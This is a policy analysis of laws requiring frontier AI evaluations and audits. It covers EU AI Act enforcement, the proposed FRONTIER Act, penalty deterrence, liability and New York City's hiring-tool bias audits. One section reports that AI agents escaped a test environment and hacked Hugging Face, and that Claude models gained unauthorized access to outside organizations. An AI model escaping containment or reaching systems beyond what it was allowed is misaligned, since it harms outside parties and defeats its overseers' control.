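An outside reader can also catch simpler mistakes. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

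The February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate. A visible redaction shows readers that something is missing, but if a developer never includes the evidence, they may not know to ask for it. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the public version of a verifier's report to describe omitted material as well as redactions, but the rule doesn't apply to reports that developers write themselves.

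### What a legal duty would have changed

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Anthropic would almost certainly have been in the top tier. If a licensed verifier had also done METR's work, the under secretary would have received the full report when Anthropic did, and the attorney general could have requested it along with the supporting data. Officials could have disputed the redactions. The verifier could have insisted on the check of computing power where that check was reasonably necessary for the assessment, and would have had to report any refusal by Anthropic that materially limited its work.

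The public would probably have seen much the same document, because details of how Anthropic trains its models are trade secrets. Readers would still have had to trust somebody's judgment, but an official who had seen the full evidence could have told them whether the redactions were justified.

Anthropic might also have argued that the speed of its research was outside the verifier's job. Under the bill, verifiers assess whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and the bill's list of catastrophic harms does not include faster research. A verifier could answer that safeguards designed for this year's models will become outdated sooner if the next generation arrives in half the time. Congress could settle the point by requiring verifiers to assess AI-driven acceleration of research.

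None of this would help the British committee, since the bill gives no rights to foreign legislatures. Britain would need its own disclosure duty for companies that sell models there, or an agreement with American officials to share reports.

Congress could also subpoena Anthropic, a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper that Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A subpoena could obtain this report without a new law, but a committee would have to know that the evidence existed and have enough votes to demand it. In this case it knows because Anthropic gave METR access and let it disclose that the report was redacted. If a developer never invited an evaluator, there would be no report to subpoena.

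## Attaching consequences to results and refusals

Suppose a regulator receives the full report on the virology model, with its true refusal rate of 80%, and the developer keeps selling the model unchanged. The consequences depend on which rule, if any, the developer broke. It may have obstructed or misled the evaluator, broken a promise in its safety framework, or released a model despite a result showing it was dangerous. The rules are much clearer about obstruction and broken promises than about dangerous releases.

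| Regime | Refusing or misleading an evaluator | Breaking its own framework | Releasing despite a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No separate fine, unless the developer also breaks the Act | Demands to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model; the same maximum fine for ignoring them |
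| California and New York | No required evaluator; civil penalties for false statements | Civil penalties | No power to block the model |
| Illinois | Civil penalties | Civil penalties | No power to block the model |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Emergency order if the risk is imminent; up to $10 million per violation per day for defying it |

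### Refusing or misleading an evaluator

The penalty for refusing an evaluator should be at least as large as the penalty for whatever the developer might be hiding. Otherwise, a developer that already has a terrible result would do better to refuse the evaluator and pay the smaller fine.

EU law follows this principle. The AI Act's rule on fines (European Commission, *Article 101*) sets the same maximum for a developer that breaks the Act's main duties, denies access to its model, ignores a request for documents or supplies misleading information. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of revenue for refusals, but the official text contains no such limit.

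The Commission can therefore fine a developer for blocking an evaluation without first proving that the model is dangerous. Blocking one "is finable on its own", as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Before the Commission had this power, it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company agreed to share in June 2026.

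In Illinois, the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that withholds necessary materials from its auditor. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general seek daily penalties. If a developer refused for 30 days to let its verifier test the virology model without safeguards, and a court agreed that the verifier reasonably needed to do so, the developer could owe up to $30 million. A daily penalty suits refusals because it keeps growing until the developer complies.

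A legislature could also tell officials to treat a refused test as a failed one. Developers would then gain no advantage by refusing a test to hide a bad result, and nobody would have to calculate a fine. The rule would need a quick way to settle disputes, since evaluators sometimes ask for more than they need.

### Breaking a safety framework

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, the same maximum applies if the developer makes a banned false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't publish a required document. In New York, a first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million.

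California's penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a release report, but the clause provides no fine for failing to do so.

The maximum penalty "per violation" also depends on how violations are counted. Suppose a developer promised to repeat its virology test every three months and skipped it for a year. A court might count one broken promise or four missed tests, so the maximum could be $1 million or $4 million. A statute could settle this by counting each missed test as a separate violation.

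The EU has no direct fine for breaking a framework. The Commission would have to show that the developer also broke the Act, for example by failing to reduce a systemic risk. But when it sets a fine, it must take commitments under the Code of Practice into account. Christoph explains that if a developer under investigation offers to retrain the virology model, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and take no further action. If the developer then breaks the commitment, the Commission can reopen the case under its July 2026 regulation.

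### Releasing a model despite a bad result

None of the three state laws lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. If a developer's framework promises only to "consider" test results, the developer can still release a model after considering a very bad result.

The EU does have blocking powers. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer for new safeguards when an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article describes these as requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined the full 3%.

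In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings. To do this, the Commission needs both a risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A developer that sold the virology model without fixing it would probably have broken its duty under the Act to reduce systemic risk. These powers work best on models that run on the developer's own servers, because no order can retrieve the copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them.

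The FRONTIER Act would give the secretary of commerce a similar power over models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office describes a process with these steps:

1. A licensed verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order expires after 45 days.
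3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. To renew it, the secretary must make a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then challenge it in federal court in Washington.

A developer that willfully defied an order would also commit a crime.

The secretary's power to act depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". A broad reading covers almost any dangerous model, because the risk is present from the day the model goes on sale, even if the disaster is years away. If the word covers only a disaster that is about to happen, the secretary could do nothing about the virology model even after a verifier concluded that its risks outweigh its benefits.

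Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on this ground only through these orders, so no other agency could fill the gap. Congress could add a slower power for risks that are serious but not imminent, giving developers, say, 60 days to fix safeguards their verifiers had found inadequate.

### Anthropic's test for blocking a model

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. As Hashim describes it, the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

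The best argument for this test is that a power to switch off a company's main product is easy to abuse. An official could threaten a developer that had criticized the government, and even a 45-day order could lose the developer many customers. A judge with no stake in the dispute offers real protection against such abuse. Hashim, who dislikes the draft, sees it as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch".

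The arguments against it concern speed, expertise and balance. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model can go offline while the developer contests the order, whereas Anthropic's draft would leave it on sale while the department prepared its case, unless the court granted a quick temporary order. A judge who had never seen a virology evaluation would also have to decide without giving special weight to the views of people who had seen one.

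Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale. He adds that the draft would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending models over catastrophic risk, so blocking a model would probably be harder than it is today.

Congress could keep the protection without these weaknesses by letting the secretary suspend a model for 14 days and requiring a court to approve anything longer. The judge could consider the harm on both sides and give the evaluator's findings as much weight as their quality deserved. This would limit the damage from a spiteful order to two weeks and still let the government act the same day.

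### How large a penalty needs to be

A penalty makes cheating unprofitable if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. The developer breaks even at this probability:

**break-even probability = gain from skipping the test ÷ penalty**

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $30 billion. The maximum EU fine, 3% of that revenue, is $900 million. A proper virology evaluation costs $2 million and delays the release by four weeks, which costs the developer another $98 million in profit. The developer would therefore save $100 million by skipping the evaluation.

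| Gain from skipping | Break-even probability with a $900 million fine | Break-even probability with a $1 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000, from using a slightly cheaper test | 0.06% | 50% |
| $2 million, from saving the whole fee | 0.2% | Not even certain detection deters |
| $100 million, from the fee and the earlier release | 11% | Not even certain detection deters |

The $1 million penalty is less than the evaluator's fee, and a company of this size earns that much revenue in about 18 minutes. A daily penalty is a stronger deterrent. At $1 million a day, a year-long violation could cost $365 million, so it would make financial sense only if the developer thought the chance of getting caught was below about 27%.

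The European figure is a strong deterrent only if the developer expects a fine close to the maximum. A fine of 0.3% would be $90 million, and skipping the test would still be profitable even if the Commission always caught it. Fines must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can reduce or increase them. Political pressure may also deter the Commission. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under another law.

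The chance of detection is hard to estimate. Before the Commission's powers took effect, Ana Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They can't watch every test at every company, but the Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the yearly chance of discovery were 3%, the chance over five years would be about 14%, just above the break-even point. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may notice a skipped test long before an official does.

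Losing access to a market could cost the developer more than a fine. If the developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a complete 60-day block would cost it nearly $1 billion in sales. In practice it would lose less, because some customers would switch to its older models.

A drafter can rearrange the formula to calculate the penalty. If officials expect to catch one violation in ten, and the gain is $100 million, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. If they caught half of all violations, it would only have to exceed $200 million. Improving detection is often easier than passing a law with a fine of more than $1 billion.

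### The first European enforcement

*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical discussions with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers available when discussions aren't enough. The Commission began gently, titling its requests of August 24, 2026, "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

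The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. Nemko, a testing and certification company, adds that the Commission asked what access developers had given to outside evaluators and what they had done about the evaluators' safety recommendations. A developer that didn't follow a recommendation now has to explain why to a regulator, even if it had no legal duty to follow it.

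The first serious test of these powers came from accidents during the developers' own testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

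Both companies also volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The Office then sent them formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

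By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

It may not have the power to punish them. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of official answers about the Act, explains that the Act doesn't cover research and development before a model's release. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry thinks this settles the question. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer put an agent into service if it escaped from a test.

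An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, saying that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a reason to regulate these accidents, but it doesn't show that the Act covers them.

The exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that this exclusion applies because the escape reached Hugging Face's computers. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an accidental escape. The Commission might do better to argue that the incidents exposed poor risk management for models the companies already sold in Europe. It would then have to connect the failures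 in the test environment to those models.

A legislature can avoid this dispute by stating that the duty to contain a model starts when testing does.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has opened an investigation without any evaluation law. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (orders similar to subpoenas) for documents about safety incidents. The investigation also covers other AI companies, according to Bot Mutiny. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

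The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer advertised a 92% refusal rate while its own records showed 80%, the agency could call that deceptive, even if no law required the test. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the broad ban on such practices, but it can obtain an order governing the company's conduct and seek penalties if the company violates it.

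This power depends on what a developer tells its customers. A developer that ran no tests and made no safety claims would be harder to accuse of deception, but the agency could still argue that selling an untested product was unfair.

### How courts use evaluation records

A person harmed by a model can sue for compensation even if no regulator acts. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Evaluation records help show what the developer knew and whether it could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost.

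American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a sunken barge. Under this formula, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a $5 million filter for the virology model would have prevented an accident that caused $2 billion in harm. If the developer's tests suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance of the accident, the expected harm was $2 million, and leaving out the filter looks defensible. If they suggested a 1 in 100 chance, the expected harm was $20 million, and leaving it out looks negligent. Tests rarely give such a clear probability, so each side's experts would argue about what the results meant.

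The victim first has to get the records. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. This could reveal the four worse runs that a developer left out when it published the 92%. Some companies ask their lawyers to commission sensitive tests, hoping to keep the results confidential. That can protect what the company and its lawyers wrote to each other, but not the underlying facts. A court can punish a company that destroys records when it should expect a lawsuit.

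A favorable evaluation helps the developer in court but doesn't guarantee a win. A judge may ask whether the evaluator had enough access and whether the developer withheld information from it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report that described material limits on the verifier's access would help a victim argue that the verifier had too little access.

The first cases over the summer's incidents have started. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

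The EU's revised **Product Liability Directive** will soon make it easier for people to win such cases. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover a company's lost profits, so a business whose website went down would have to rely on other law.

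Suppose an AI health app tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a medicine. The patient's doctor confirms the poisoning, and the patient has a copy of the app's answer. If the patient sues, these facts make the claim plausible, so a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of dosage advice. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

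The court must presume that the app was defective if the developer refuses, if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove the case, showing that a defect was likely can be enough. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

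In Europe, a developer that skips a legally required evaluation could therefore face both a regulator's fine and a presumption that its product was defective, if a court decides that the duty to evaluate is a safety rule of this kind. It is unclear whether Article 55 of the AI Act counts as such a rule, because it was written to address risks to society as a whole.

### The incentive not to test

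If evaluation records can help victims win lawsuits, a developer may prefer not to have any. If an employee writes in an email that "the model gave dangerous help in one of every five attempts," the victims' lawyers can use it as evidence against the developer.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the virology model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. If the developer never tests it, victims have a 20% chance of proving negligence. If the developer tests it, finds the problem and does nothing, that chance rises to 80%. Fixing the problem would cost $30 million and cut the chance of harm to 1%.

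| Developer's choice | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $100 million | $20 million |
| Test and do nothing | $100 million | $80 million |
| Test and fix the problem | $10 million | $32 million, including the fix |

The fix costs $30 million and prevents $90 million in expected harm, so society benefits from it. But the developer does best by never running the test, even if the test is free.

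Courts already limit the incentive to avoid testing. Negligence depends on what a careful developer would have known, so failing to test can itself be negligent. But the victim has to persuade a court that careful developers run the particular test, which is difficult while the science is young and companies' practices vary.

A legal duty to test makes that argument much easier. If skipping a required test raised the victims' chance of winning from 20% to 80%, not testing would cost the developer $80 million, and testing and fixing the problem would become its cheapest choice. The European directive has a similar effect. It lets a developer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the court judges this by the general state of scientific knowledge, not by what the developer itself knew.

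A duty to test covers only the tests that someone thought to require. If an engineer suspects an unusual problem, the company's lawyers may still advise against investigating it. A safe harbor could encourage these voluntary tests by reducing penalties for developers that find, report and fix a problem.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a policy of this kind for pollution. A company that discovers a violation through its own audit can avoid the punitive part of the penalty if it reports the violation within 21 days and corrects it promptly, usually within 60 days. It may still have to give up whatever money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy doesn't cover violations found through monitoring that the law already requires.

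An AI safe harbor could copy most of this, with a shorter deadline for dangerous problems. It should protect developers only from penalties, so that victims could still claim compensation and use the test records as evidence. A developer that found the 80% refusal rate and reported it, but kept selling the model unchanged, would get no protection.

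## Checking whether a requirement works in practice

A legislature can set large penalties and still not know whether its evaluation law makes anyone safer. Suppose that two years after a law takes effect, the regulator announces that every developer has filed a report and that 95% of the reports list no serious fault. The virology model could have been on sale for those two years, answering one dangerous request in five, because its developer commissioned a test too easy to reveal the problem.

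To find out whether the law works, someone has to ask four questions in this order:

1. Do the companies that the law covers comply with it?
2. Do the evaluations find faults?
3. Do companies change anything as a result?
4. Does harm fall?

Compliance and faults are the easiest to count, but the numbers can be misleading. A high compliance rate may mean that the law requires very little. A low fault rate may mean that the products are good or that the evaluators are lenient. In Gujarat, for example, lenient auditors reported that nearly every plant met a limit that most plants were exceeding. A rise in reported faults can be a good sign if evaluators have become more thorough.

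Changes to a model are better evidence that a requirement works. If the developer retrains the virology model and a different evaluator then measures a refusal rate of 97%, the model has improved, although the developer might have retrained it without the requirement. The law is meant to reduce harm, but counting disasters wouldn't show whether it reduces catastrophic harm, because most years would pass without a disaster even if the law did nothing. Regulators would have to rely on near misses, incident reports and independent tests of the models on sale.

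Hiring discrimination is common enough to measure, so it should be easier to tell whether a law about hiring software works. New York City has officially enforced such a law since July 2023, and researchers have studied it closely.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores job applications. An employer can't use such a tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

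The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each ethnicity and each combination of the two. Suppose it selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 25 of 100 from another. The auditor divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

**impact ratio = 25% ÷ 40% = 0.625**

American enforcement agencies have traditionally used a rule of thumb, the "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.8, the tool would have to select 32 people from the less successful group instead of 25. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt this rule. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law imposes no duty when an audit finds a disparity. An employer can publish the 0.625 ratio and keep using the tool, although it might then face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

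When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that employers set their own cutoffs. Few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of those are men, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.43. The law requires the auditor to report the first ratio but not the second.

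### Searching for the audits of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary job seeker could find the required documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

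| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. These figures may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits. The list also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

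It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The study doesn't show that, because Wright and colleagues identify seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and some of them are perfectly legal:

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
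| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It paid for an audit and kept the results private | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It sends the notice to applicants by email or post | No, but it still has to post the audit |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, for the audit, which must be conspicuous |

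Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required, because the law largely leaves that decision to the employer. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use identical software, one that gives the score the most weight needs an audit, while one that weighs the score and the interview equally doesn't, and applicants can't check which is which. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

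Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. By the researchers' calculation, breaking the law for a whole year costs at most $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.625 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

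### What the published audits found

The audits that employers did publish look reassuring or alarming, depending on whether one counts low impact ratios or audits that contain at least one. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in them, of which only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of those contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different samples and count different things. Each audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%.

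Missing data make both figures unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in group A and 36 of 100 in group B, which gives a comfortable impact ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants left the ethnicity question blank. If all 50 belonged to group B, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 24% (36 ÷ 150), if the tool rejected them all, to 57% (86 ÷ 150), if it selected them all. The impact ratio would then be between 0.6 and 1.43.

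Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This figure assumes that the missing applicants all belong to a single group, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in a document that employers may present as proof of fairness.

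Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

A few audits hardly tested the tool. The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so they can't reveal whether the real tool is biased. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

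### The Comptroller's test calls

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, from June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the department was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination, and that the city hadn't given it new resources to make up for this. The department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

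The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, found one reason complaints were so rare. The office's auditors called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the review is similar.

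For the Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies' audits. The department had found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers had posted the results. Nobody has proved these violations, but a few borderline cases can't explain a gap this large.

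The choice of companies was a more basic weakness. All 32 came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, and all had already published an audit. Even a perfect review of these companies could not have found an employer that had not published one.

In its response, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the city's technology office, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, set up ways to find unreported violations, or fully investigate those the Comptroller had found.

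The department sees little evidence of a problem because it waits for complaints. Most of the test complaints never reached it, and applicants rarely know enough about an employer's hiring process to make a real one. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that proactive enforcement is allowed. The statute could have prevented this disagreement by stating clearly whether the department has that power.

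Enforcement may now get stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to lead consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has shown an early interest in algorithmic decision-making. The department also has more money, more staff and a new research division. It refused the Comptroller's recommendations before these changes, so it could still decide to look for the missing audits.

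### Whether hiring became fairer

One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. The researchers think the law is most likely to help in this way, by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. But we can't tell from one reply how often this happens.

Switching off a tool doesn't necessarily make hiring fairer, either. If the tool's impact ratio is 0.75 and the company's recruiters would achieve only 0.6 without it, switching it off makes hiring less fair. Nobody would know, because the law doesn't require employers to publish the same figures for decisions people make unaided. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law require this.

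Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from different years to see whether tools were improving, but they found a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later audits appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a tool had changed. Some new reports had also replaced the old ones at the same web address, so the old results disappeared unless somebody had saved a copy.

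More than three years after the law took effect, there is no good evidence on whether it has reduced discrimination. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. To measure bias in hiring, researchers would also have to study rejected applicants.

The city could have made this much easier by collecting a year of hiring data before the law took effect, or by applying the law to some industries earlier than others so that researchers could compare them. There are too few frontier AI developers for that kind of comparison, but a regulator could run the same independent test, with secret questions, on each company's models before and after an evaluation law takes effect.

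### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, avoids some of New York's problems. The European Commission decides which platforms and search engines are large enough to need a yearly audit, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It publishes the list, so anyone can notice a missing report. The auditor must assess compliance with all the Act's obligations to "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024).

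*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the Act requires an auditor's opinion to be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify not doing so.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a company is covered | In practice, the company | The European Commission |
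| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The company | The company |
| What the auditor assesses | Differences between groups in selection or scores | Compliance with the Act's obligations |
| What follows a bad result | Nothing under this law | Recommendations that the platform must follow or answer |

For the first round of reports, published in late 2024, the accounting firm EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY audits of YouTube, Snapchat, Pinterest and several Google services. A firm with this many clients can compare platforms, but a flaw in its method could leave the same problem unnoticed on most of the platforms Europeans use.

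Critics want auditors to test more and rely less on paperwork. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines first-round reports on social media platforms, argues for auditing the platforms' algorithms directly. One duty it considers is offering users recommendations that aren't based on profiling. An auditor could confirm that the app has such a setting and that the company has a policy about it, but this wouldn't show whether the setting works. To test that, the auditor could create accounts, use them to watch only football videos, turn profiling off, and see whether football still fills the feed.

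*Doing Audits Right?* covers another way to test, by sampling content and analyzing it legally. Suppose a platform claims it correctly decides 95% of complaints about illegal posts. An auditor who reviews 50 decisions picked by the platform learns almost nothing about the overall rate. If the auditor instead draws 400 decisions at random, and lawyers who judge them again agree with 95%, the true rate is probably within about two percentage points of 95%.

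There is little public evidence of what platforms changed because of the audits, and even less that users came to less harm. A platform's reply to its auditor records what it promises to do, and the published reports leave out confidential material. The Commission was also investigating several of the same platforms at the time, so a change could have come from the audit, the investigation or neither. Whenever the Commission finds that a platform has broken a duty, it could at least check the auditor's work by publishing what the auditor had concluded about that duty.

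Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can require a report from a "skilled person" to help it investigate a possible failure or understand a particular risk. This more selective approach can focus the work where Ofcom has doubts, but it may miss problems Ofcom doesn't suspect.

### Signs of an audit that only reassures

An audit is suspect if the company being audited chose its scope. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The auditor can also pool data from several employers, so a company may publish results based on few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in different employers' reports. The city could have prevented this by requiring auditors to use data on each employer's own applicants,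 and the cutoff it actually uses, wherever there were enough data. Illinois's AI audits have a similar weakness because they check a framework that the developer wrote. Minimum requirements for frameworks would reduce this weakness.

When companies can decide for themselves whether a requirement covers them, officials can't tell from a missing report whether a company is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. A legislature could also require any company that claims an exemption to file a short signed explanation that officials could check. For frontier AI, the law could require every developer above half the compute threshold to report how much compute it used.

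A complaints channel may exist but not work. Test calls like the Comptroller's are an inexpensive way to check, and a regulator could make them every month and publish how many reached the right official. Each complainant should get a reference number and a deadline for a reply. Even a perfect hotline would miss many violations, because people harmed by a biased tool or a badly tested model often don't know what caused the harm. Officials therefore also need the power and staff to look for violations themselves.

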